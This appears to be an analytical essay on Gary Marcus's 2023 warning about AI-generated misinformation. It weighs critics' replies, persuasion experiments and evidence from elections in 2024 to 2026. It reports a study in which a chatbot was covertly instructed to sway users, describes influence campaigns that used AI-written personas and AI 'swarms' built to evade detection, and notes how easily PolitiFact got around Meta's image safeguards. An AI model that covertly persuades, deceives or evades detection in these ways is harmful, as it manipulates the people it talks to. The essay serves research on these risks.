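# Gary Marcus's 2023 Atlantic essay "Why Are We Letting the AI Crisis Just Happen?"

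## What did the essay argue, and what prompted it?

*Why Are We Letting the AI Crisis Just Happen?* is a short opinion essay that The Atlantic published on 13 March 2023. In it, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that bad actors would use large language models to mass-produce misinformation, that democracy might not withstand so much of it, and that the 2024 elections could be unlike any before them. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, runs on one. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive; when they do, it is called disinformation.

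Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and, according to Project Syndicate's author page, *Gary Marcus*, the founder of two AI companies. He had been criticising neural networks, the family of learning systems that includes language models, since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He was unusual in calling the technology dangerous while also thinking it was worse than its makers believed, and this position shapes the whole argument.

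Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on the Friday before the essay was published, and Marcus already had an example of machine-written nonsense about it. OpenAI released GPT-4 the day after publication, so the essay still calls the model "reportedly soon-to-arrive". Microsoft had rebuilt its Bing search engine around a language model in February, and Google had shown off a rival, Bard, in a marketing video containing a historical error. Axios' *Chatbots trigger next misinformation nightmare* (2023), published three weeks before the essay, linked that error to a $100 billion fall in the share value of Google's parent company. The experts Axios consulted had already named bad actors as the biggest misinformation threat from the new tools, a worry that the essay argued more fully. Axios also quoted Marcus, who said that things were "getting worse fast".

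### From a false sentence to a failing democracy

Marcus starts with a technical fault in neural networks, which he says tend to overgeneralise by applying what is true of one individual to others who resemble that individual. An early network given the fact that his aunt Esther had won the lottery might have applied it to all aunts, or to all Esthers. His modern example is Galactica, a language model for scientific text that Meta released in November 2022. Galactica reportedly produced the statement that Elon Musk had died in a Tesla crash in 2018. Someone did die in a Tesla that year, and Marcus, who could see only the model's output, guesses that it applied this fact to Musk because he shared a few attributes with the victim, including a tie to the carmaker. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no source.

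Marcus explained more clearly why fluent text can be false in a piece he had written a few months earlier for Scientific American, *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. He describes language models as models of how people string words together. People mostly write about the world as it is, so a system that has learned their habits will often be right. But it doesn't check a sentence against the facts before producing it, so it can also produce false sentences that are as well formed as true ones.

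Second, Marcus argues that companies release these systems with little transparency and often without enough vetting, although researchers have documented the faults for years.

Marcus then turns from accidental errors to deliberate deception. If a machine can write plausible falsehoods for almost no money, the people who used to pay for them stand to gain. His examples are troll farms (offices whose staff post propaganda under false identities) and bots (automated social media accounts that pose as people). States have used both in influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts to shape opinion. Marcus imagines a state-backed troll farm with a large budget and its own customised model, and describes the result as an "information-sphere disaster". He cites a 2020 warning by Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory that the supply of disinformation would soon be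 infinite, and says that moment has arrived.

Marcus finally argues that mass-produced falsehood would push people, who already sort themselves into echo chambers, further towards the extremes. He invokes the "Firehose of Falsehood", a label from a 2016 report on Russian propaganda by the research institute RAND. The method relies on spreading so many stories that the audience ends up unsure what it can trust, even if the stories contradict one another and nobody believes any particular one. Marcus argues that authoritarians can step in when people are this unsure.

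The essay's whole argument depends on Marcus's claim that more false text means more people reading it and being changed by it. He states this claim without arguing for it. He gives examples of models producing falsehoods, but none of people being influenced by them. His critics targeted this gap.

The essay is also almost entirely about text. Its argument doesn't involve deepfakes (images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to look or sound real) or cheap fakes, which mislead by older means such as cropping, slowing, re-editing or false captions. Both became prominent once people started looking for AI in actual elections.

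### What the examples support

Marcus opens with two examples of people using AI or planning to. Andrew Torba, chief executive of the far-right social network Gab, had said that his company was developing AI tools to "uphold a Christian worldview". Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, had temporarily closed to submissions because it was swamped with AI-written stories, which influencers had been promoting as a way to get rich quick.

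Torba had only announced an intention, which shows that an ideologue found the tools attractive, and few would have doubted that. Clarkesworld is the more interesting case, even though nobody there was spreading falsehoods, because it shows the supply mechanism working on a small scale. Producing a submission came to take almost no effort, reading one took as much work as before, and a magazine that had accepted submissions from everyone had to stop taking them. Public debate may not work the same way, because an editor has to look at every submission, while a voter scrolling through a feed sees only what other people or an algorithm pass along.

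The remaining examples come from people probing the models. Before Meta withdrew Galactica, the journalist Tristan Greene got it to write scientific-looking articles on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass, citing studies that did not exist. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick got the new Bing to write five paragraphs describing an advanced dinosaur civilisation. DeepMind researcher Dileep George got a model to write a paragraph claiming that OpenAI and GPT-5, which did not yet exist, helped cause the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

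In each of these examples, someone sought false text and the model produced it. Only the Musk story looks like an unprompted mistake. Most of the evidence therefore concerns models' readiness to write whatever someone asks for, which fits the second half of the argument better than the first. Marcus had already used the dinosaur text in his newsletter post *Two frightening things before breakfast*, where he called it "simultaneously more fluent but less true" and then wondered what bad actors might do with such tools.

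### LeCun's objection

Marcus presents the opposing view through Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of modern neural networks. According to Marcus, LeCun had argued that Galactica would not make it any easier to spread misinformation online than it already was. LeCun also argued that the embarrassing outputs were neither surprising nor worrying, because bad input to a machine gives bad output.

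Marcus replies that bad input cannot explain the Musk story, since the falsehood presumably appeared nowhere in the text Meta used to train Galactica. The model had assembled it from true pieces. He then says that the potential scale of the problem is reason enough to worry, whatever one thinks of isolated examples.

This answers the second objection fairly well. Musk was alive, and a corpus of scientific text is unlikely to contain reports of his death, so the model probably did generate something new. The dinosaur example is weaker because the user supplied the premise. But Marcus doesn't answer the first objection, because LeCun was talking about how falsehood spreads and Marcus responds with how much of it someone could produce. Making the text easier to write changes little if writing it was never the hard part of a propaganda campaign, and the essay gives no evidence that it was.

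### Does error have anything to do with propaganda?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary on fears about AI misinformation, distinguish false answers given to honest users from falsehoods that liars produce in bulk. They mostly set aside the first problem because they see no clear way for well-intentioned users' mistakes to spread far enough to endanger society. They cite one of Marcus's earlier essays under concerns about the quantity of misinformation.

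Marcus runs together accidental falsehoods and deliberate misuse. The accidental falsehoods come first, but they matter less than that placement suggests, because a propagandist only needs a model that complies. If a company built a system that never stated a falsehood by mistake but would write one on request, troll farms could still use it. They might even prefer it, since a lie surrounded by accurate detail is harder to catch. When Beres (2023), in *AI's 'Fog of War'*, asked Marcus nine months later how the piece had aged, he explained that he had feared deliberate misuse "because these systems aren't smart enough to know when they're being abused". Recognising a user's purpose is a separate ability from getting facts right, and a system could be good at one and poor at the other.

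Some connection remains, which the earlier *Scientific American* piece shows more clearly. An independent researcher, Shawn Oakley, asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation". The reply cited a nonexistent study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which had supposedly found that the COVID-19 vaccine worked in about 2 people out of 100. Oakley had asked for false claims, but ChatGPT supplied the journal and the figure. The tendency to make things up, which makes a model unreliable as a reference work, also gives propagandists convincing details they would otherwise have to invent.

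Errors also matter much more to honest users of language models than to dishonest ones. A hospital or a newspaper cannot use a model that makes things up one time in twenty, but a firehose campaign can, because its stories were never meant to be consistent. Marcus wrote that for propagandists, the unreliability of language models is "not an obstacle, but a virtue". This difference seems to me the best reason for putting the two halves in one essay.

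The forecast therefore depends little on hallucination. Most of the case about troll farms would have been unaffected if every model had stopped making mistakes in April 2023. Likewise, even a large number of chatbot errors is weak evidence that anyone is using chatbots to subvert an election.

### An earlier and bolder version

The line about virtue comes from *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, which Marcus published in his newsletter in December 2022, less than a month after ChatGPT appeared. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reprinted it as *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022), and Scientific American ran the adapted version with the vaccine example. The newsletter piece's argument is close to that of the Atlantic essay. Marcus argues that the models are a threat because they are unreliable, they cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can easily automate them to produce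 misinformation at unprecedented scale.

Marcus gave figures for the cost of propaganda elsewhere, though not in the Atlantic essay. He wrote that Russian troll farms spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, while a custom-trained language model could now be had "for keeps" for less than $500,000, and that the price would soon drop. At that rate, the troll farms spent about $500,000 every two weeks.

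The comparison is weaker than it looks because one figure is the running cost of a whole operation, including people to manage the accounts and keep up with the news, while the other is a one-off price for a model that writes text. Buying the model saves only the share of the million that went on writing, and Marcus does not say what that share was. His wording also became stronger in later versions. In the newsletter, the models are "on a path to" reducing the cost of disinformation to zero; in Scientific American, they reduce it to zero. A 2023 podcast that Marcus presented for Aventine includes the line that the cost of creating misinformation "has basically gone to zero".

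The December essay also makes bolder claims about consequences. Marcus writes there that society is "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation", and that the first wave has already reached Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong. He also puts more emphasis on the fact that nobody could recall the technology. Meta withdrew the public version of Galactica after three days, but it had already released the model openly, making it an early example of what people now call an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Marcus raises the same problem in The Atlantic when he discusses watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as made by a particular AI system, because a bad actor can use a model that has none. His other two remedies there are penalties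 for lying at scale and a new kind of AI that detects falsehood. The larger programme associated with him, which includes pre-release safety checks and national and global AI agencies, comes from later interviews and testimony.

### What the essay predicted

In the Atlantic essay, Marcus makes five claims that later events could support or weaken, and he is much more confident in some than in others.

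1. False text is now so cheap that its supply is effectively unlimited. There is no hedge on this one; he says the moment has come.
2. States and other bad actors will put language models to work in propaganda. He writes that they "could" do so easily, though the passage reads as if he expects it.
3. Software for telling machine-written text from human writing does not work well. This was a statement about March 2023, when he judged that no detector had proved particularly effective, but his picture of an arms race between spammers and filters implies that the trouble would last.
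4. The 2024 elections "could" be unlike anything seen before.
5. Democracy "may well" be overwhelmed by misinformation and the polarisation it brings, perhaps quite soon, unless people start fighting back now.

Marcus's claims get vaguer as the stakes rise. Anyone can check whether a troll farm has used a chatbot, but "unlike anything seen before" doesn't specify a country or a kind of difference. One reader might count a single forged robocall as confirmation, while another might count only a stolen election. The claim about democracy is conditional, so if democracy holds up, Marcus can say that people fought back in time. Settling that would require an account of what they did and whether it worked.

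Marcus wrote "could" and "may well" but gave no number, so it is unclear how likely he thought the outcome was. Those words are fair in a warning, which can be worth giving even if the outcome never happens. By December 2023 he was describing the election worry to Beres in milder terms, saying that the 2024 elections "might be impacted", which he still thought "a very reasonable expectation".

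## How was it received, and why did critics call such fears overblown?

Few people published replies to the Atlantic essay. Many others shared Marcus's fear, and the researchers who responded to it at length either cited a different piece of his or mentioned him only in passing. The most direct commentary on the essay comes from The Atlantic and Marcus himself.

Three weeks after publication, Marcus spoke to the American public radio programme Marketplace for *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023). He had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI, and his most immediate concern was that "the 2024 election is going to be a train wreck". The essay had only said that the elections could be unlike any before. He expected fake stories that looked like the work of real publications, in so many variations that people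 would end up believing nothing. He also said that misinformation might already have risen, "but we don't really know", because it is hard to measure, which also makes forecasts about its quantity hard to check.

Nine months after the essay, Beres, a senior editor at The Atlantic, introduced his interview with Marcus by observing that the world had not yet seen "total catastrophe of the sort Marcus and others have warned about". He added that it might still be coming and that his own opinion seemed to change by the day. Marcus stood by the election warning and said that his core concerns were "still very much serious problems". The only evidence he offered was that people kept emailing him hallucinations from the latest models. It was too early to settle much in December 2023, because the elections he had warned about had not yet taken place. Marcus was still making the argument the following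 September, when Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quoted his new book on the "damage to democracy" from AI-produced misinformation. He doesn't appear to have reviewed the essay's predictions one by one since then.

### Is there a shortage of misinformation?

The Atlantic had already printed the objection that critics would develop most fully. In December 2022 Alice Marwick, who studies disinformation, discussed with one of the magazine's writers a possible deepfake accusing Joe Biden of paedophilia. She said, in a passage reproduced in CITAP's *Alice Marwick on ChatGPT and disinformation*, that people who worry mainly about the forgery are ignoring why such a claim "would be resonant", which depends on somebody being ready to believe it.

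Simon, Altay and Mercier made this into a general argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* in October 2023. The Marcus piece they cite is the Communications of the ACM version of *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, not the Atlantic essay, but their reply applies equally to both.

The critics argue that producing more misinformation will increase its spread only if it was previously scarce or if many people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find. They see no evidence of either. Misinformation is already free and plentiful, and most of it goes unnoticed. A small, very active minority consumes most of it, while the average internet user consumes very little. People in that minority have no special access to misinformation, but they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they will accept almost any story that fits the broad narrative they favour. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in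 every country, yet they are more popular in more corrupt ones. Extra posts also have to compete for the same limited attention.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that even if AI makes falsehoods more convincing as well as more numerous, it can also improve reliable news, which people see far more of than misinformation. They cite a 2022 paper by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier for the estimate that the appeal of false content would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content for AI to tip the balance towards misinformation. A simple ratio gives about the same range. If 5% of the news people consume is false and 95% is reliable, making the reliable part 1% more appealing adds as much to what people consume as making the false part 19% more appealing. If only 1% is false, the false part has to become 99% more appealing.

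This is a good reason to doubt that the average person's news will become mostly false. But the estimate compares how much AI helps reliable outlets with how much it helps falsehoods, so it depends on reliable outlets getting some benefit. If they got none, any improvement in falsehoods would increase their share, though from a very low base. The estimate also treats every item as equally important, but one forged recording the night before a vote could do more harm than a thousand ignored articles.

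Forgers may not need better tools. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Photoshop has been around for decades and that fact-checkers struggle more with low-tech fakes and real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. An essay in The New Atlantis compares two fakes from the war in Ukraine. Critics debunked a cartoonish deepfake of President Zelensky within minutes in March 2022, but investigators needed a week to disprove a physically staged bomb attack, and by then Russia had invaded.

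Even messages that reach people usually change few minds. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, note that campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect, on average, on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found minimal effects. Open advertising is an imperfect stand-in for fake news stories, but the experiment does test whether repetition alone works. It is the best evidence against Marcus's premise, which he does not argue for, that more text means more influence.

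The critics answer the firehose argument less well. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They use it to show that people aren't gullible, but it also shows that people already lean towards believing nothing, the failure Marcus described on the radio. However, false content still has to reach an audience, and the critics add that alarming predictions about AI can themselves lower trust in accurate news.

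### The cost of reaching people

About a week before the essay appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked why nobody had seen the expected wave of AI disinformation. Meta's language model LLaMA had just leaked, but slightly weaker open models had been available for years. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), they wrote that they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study, but knew of many cases of people using the models to save time or make money, including the flood of submissions to Clarkesworld. They expected "people like Gary Marcus" to have important counterarguments, but said that if no malicious cases emerged over the next few months, everyone should rethink the risk.

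Their explanation was that propagandists could already produce lies cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) developed the point three months later in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. They argue that getting a lie into people's feeds costs far more than writing it, and that generative AI does not reduce that cost. Their example is a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly affected the stock market in May 2023. It was badly made with AI, and its fence bars blurred into one another. It spread because the Twitter account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made the account look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. An old photograph of a bombing, posted in the same way, might have worked as well.

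I think the claim that AI does nothing for distribution is too strong. Elsewhere in the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that TikTok's algorithm recommends videos based on their content, regardless of who made them, and that some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views. On such a platform, someone who can make a thousand videos for the price of one gets a thousand chances at free distribution. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* also treats the effect on distribution as an open question.

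Marcus has since co-authored a fuller version of this reply, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which has 22 authors. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared aim while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of them. They would join online communities, win followers, and like and repeat one another's messages so that a view seemed to have wide and independent support. People often adjust their opinions to what they think their peers believe, so a hundred apparently separate accounts may persuade them when one account repeating itself a hundred times would not. Software that looks for suspiciously similar accounts would also have more trouble finding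 these agents.

If this works, the bottleneck the critics described matters less, because the same software writes the posts and builds an audience for them. But Schroeder and his co-authors don't measure whether a swarm has changed anyone's vote, and they call their routes to harm "conditional claims that may materialize". They also acknowledge that during the Russian troll farm's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. On this evidence, the Twitter part of the million dollars a month that Marcus had cited bought very little persuasion, although Schroeder's team adds that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust.

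Most of the evidence on both sides comes from rich countries. Simon, Altay and Mercier say they rely mainly on data from wealthy democracies with competitive media and can't rule out a larger negative effect elsewhere. Some researchers are now starting to study other countries. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), for example, is about the risk to democracy and development in Africa.

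### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier consider chatbots that pose as real people on social media, form relationships with individuals and then feed them misinformation. They call this "entirely speculative at the moment" and leave it out of their argument. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud. Researchers have since run large experiments on persuasion by conversation, and the results are much less favourable to the critics than those on political advertising.

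*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could earn cash bonuses. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI, but it was still more persuasive than they were.

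The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which claims were false. These results come closer to supporting Marcus's premise than anything in his essay, since more text was more persuasive and truth made little difference. But the participants typically talked for 14 minutes and had agreed to take part, which a troll farm's audience has not.

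The researchers also tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence over a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers asked again four and a half months later. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

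In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to spend eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

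The researchers expressed the results as changes in support for a hypothetical ballot proposal. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by an estimated 1 point, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

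Opportunities to make the argument were rare, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic that touches on jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted participants had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics. By the end, 40% had never encountered it. Participants who encountered it more often were no more persuaded than those who encountered it less, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Targeted users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

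This result supports the critics, because it measures the gap between how much AI can sway a willing listener and how much it does so in ordinary use. But the experiment tests a different threat from the one in the essay. It imitates a company quietly altering its own product, and such a company risks losing customers if they notice. A troll farm has no customers to lose and can argue openly, but it first has to get a stranger to talk to it. The researchers measured the 21-point shift straight after the conversation, and the British follow-up suggests that most of such a shift fades within months.

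Some critics have revised their views as the evidence has changed. Felix Simon, the lead author of *Misinformation reloaded?*, now accepts that models have become very good at persuasion, but argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that turning this ability into real-world influence may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws a sharper contrast between studies, which find superhuman persuasion, and the world outside them, where there is no evidence of it. Much of the real-world influence now depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the US midterms. About 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a recommendation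 on how to vote.

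## Did the forecast come true, in 2024 and since?

The flood of AI-written lies that Marcus feared did not appear in the 2024 elections, or at least not visibly. Since then, some propagandists have found AI more useful. American political campaigns have also begun to use it openly and on a large scale, which the essay did not foresee.

### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2023 that AI does not make lies easier to spread. They checked that view against the 2024 elections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They classified every case in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in political content worldwide by whether it was meant to deceive. Fake videos of candidates saying things they never said counted as deceptive, but parody, campaign speeches openly translated with AI, and chatbots' wrong answers to sincere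 questions did not.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In about half of those, campaigns or supporters were improving their own material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets, and a clone of his voice read them out. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

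Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. One video in the database didn't involve AI, since its makers had hired a stage actor.

This is good evidence that AI gave little new ability in 2024 to forgers who wanted only a few fakes. It is much weaker evidence about forgery at scale, which was Marcus's subject. A thousand different fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000, while AI might produce them for almost nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan priced the items one at a time, so their method could not have shown whether AI was cheaper in bulk.

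Classing cases by intent also groups chatbot errors with the harmless cases, although Marcus's first complaint was about false answers to honest users. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that not all of the non-deceptive content was benign, and cite these errors as an example.

### Older methods did most of the work

Cheap fakes were far more common than deepfakes wherever someone counted both. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which catalogued known misinformation about the US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. A fact-checker in India reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1. Some of these fakes took very little skill, such as an Indian video in which an editor cut the word "not" so that the opposition politician Rahul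 Gandhi appeared to predict victory for the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

The fact-checking site PolitiFact reached a similar verdict on the American campaign. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, found that viral falsehoods about mail-in ballots, voting machines and vote counting relied mostly on text posts and on video or images taken out of context. Even foreign operations hired actors more often than they used AI. A Russian network that analysts call Storm-1516 circulated a staged video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run. People who used AI tended to illustrate stories that were already spreading. For example, AI images of animal abuse became common online after Donald Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets.

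Trump also said repeatedly in speeches and interviews that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and with his huge audience he had little need for bots to spread the claim. By October, more than half of Americans told pollsters they were worried about non-citizens voting, though the poll can't show that his speeches caused the worry.

Meta published the lowest figure for AI's share of misinformation. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections, including those in the US, India, Indonesia and Brazil and for the European Parliament. Meta was reporting on its own platforms.

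Meta's figure and the News Literacy Project's don't necessarily conflict, because they have different denominators. The News Literacy Project's ratio of seven cheap fakes to every AI item would make AI about an eighth of the two combined. Meta compared AI content on political and social topics with fact-checked misinformation of every kind, which could include false captions, written claims and subjects unrelated to politics. AI's share of forged election videos could have been well above 1% without contradicting Meta's figure.

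### What a list of deepfakes leaves out

All of these counts depend on somebody recognising AI. People can often recognise a cloned voice or a strange-looking crowd, but a false sentence written by a language model looks like any other false sentence. If a bot had used ChatGPT to write a thousand posts about rigged voting machines, a fact-checker would most likely have classed them as ordinary text claims, the category Tuquero found prominent. The evidence from 2024 is therefore weakest on machine-written text, where Marcus's prediction was most specific.

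Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge part of this problem. They call the small number of cases surprising and say it could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that the database had gaps. They note that a list kept by the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, was of similar size, with 133 entries going back to September 2023. A second short list makes it less likely that one team missed many deepfakes, but it isn't evidence about text, which neither list was well suited to capture.

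Meta's search for covert networks is a better test for hidden bots, because its investigators look at how accounts behave together rather than what they post. They removed around 20 new networks in 2024, most of which had struggled to build a real audience. Clegg reported that these networks had made only "incremental productivity and content-generation gains" from generative AI. In September 2024, the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which assesses foreign attempts to sway Americans, also concluded that AI had not revolutionised such operations. Neither could count the networks that nobody caught, and some Russian material went to X and Telegram, where Meta cannot remove it.

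A count of fakes doesn't measure their effect either. Daniel Schiff, a political deepfake researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that misinformation about voting was unlikely to have decided the presidential election. He also thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility, mostly by exaggerating what people already believed about a candidate. His team's database contains more satire than anything else, and satire can harden people's opinions without deceiving them.

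AI can also do harm without producing any content. Trump falsely said that a real photograph of a Harris crowd was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive posts he had made on a pornography forum. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The resulting confusion is close to what Marcus feared from the firehose, though it takes very little false content to cause it.

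Schiff gives some of the credit for the quiet year to platforms, state legislatures and public warnings. This matters for judging Marcus's forecast, because he had said that democracy might be overwhelmed unless people fought back. Meta says that its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading American candidates in the month before the vote, so many people did try. However, PolitiFact easily got Meta's AI to make images supporting the pet-eating story, and anyone could run an open-weight model without such restrictions. Safeguards that were so easy to get around can't have been the main reason that AI misinformation didn't overwhelm the election, and the abundance of cheaper alternatives explains more.

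### Propagandists get better results

States and their contractors did start using language models, as Marcus expected. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an early example, an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites and short comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X. Some of this content was about the American and British elections. The operation was a small version of the troll farm in Marcus's essay, and hardly anyone read what it produced. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Influence Operation That Used ChatGPT*, OpenAI put it in the second of six categories of impact, which is for operations that have posted on several platforms but whose content, as far as there is evidence, real people have not picked up or shared widely.

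Two years later OpenAI reported two operations that had done considerably better. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* describes one, an Iranian campaign about the war between the US and Iran. Its operators invented at least seven journalists, pitched articles in their names and got almost 100 of them published or syndicated by about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets around the world. OpenAI calls the campaign "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and also lists mass commenting among its activities. The campaign resembled the work of a firm for hire, and OpenAI did not name a client or tie it to a government body. Although the journalists were fake, some statements in their articles may have been true.

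OpenAI rated this campaign 4 out of 6, although the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The rating reflects how far the material spread beyond the operators' own accounts, so appearing in real publications raises it considerably even if few readers respond. Nobody measured whether the articles changed any reader's mind.

The Russian operation got a 5. Its operators ran a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, with an invented leader, Mia Clark, and used it to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They also made fake audio, including a clip that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, in which a supposed water company employee claimed the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

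The way these operations succeeded fits the critics' account better than Marcus's. Bogus Bylines needed editors to accept its articles, and AI helped by making the applicants look real. It did not need an unlimited supply of text, since a few freelance writers could produce 100 articles. Human employees, who apparently didn't know that they worked for Russians, wrote most of the think tank's original material. In both cases the operators reached audiences through institutions that people already trusted. AI therefore did help with distribution, contrary to the flat claim that it can't, but through a small number of credible fakes rather than volume.

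These are also only the operations that used OpenAI's products and that OpenAI noticed. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records and might behave quite differently. Renée DiResta, whose 2020 warning about an infinite supply of disinformation Marcus quoted, now takes a more qualified view. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), she writes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns affect public opinion remains an open question.

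### The 2026 midterms

Political campaigns made the largest visible use of AI in an American election so far during the November 2026 midterms. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites reporting by Tuquero that they spent more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

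The multiple is large mainly because the starting point was low. Dividing $187 million by 3,000 gives about $62,000 for the whole 2024 cycle, which is very little in American politics. The growth during 2026 is more informative. In May, Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified at least $19.7 million of spending on AI ads, about 1% of what advertisers had by then spent on congressional and gubernatorial races. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had found 164 such ads. In mid-October, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported 220 ads and $137 million in spending.

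The Wesleyan researchers find these ads through disclaimers, news reports and their own staff, who look for signs of AI in the pictures. They count any ad that AI generated or enhanced, whether or not it misleads anyone. They say their total is certainly too low, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and many uses of AI are invisible. In September, 69% of the ads they had identified carried no disclosure. Closer attention may explain some of the rise over the year, but it could hardly explain a ninefold increase in six months.

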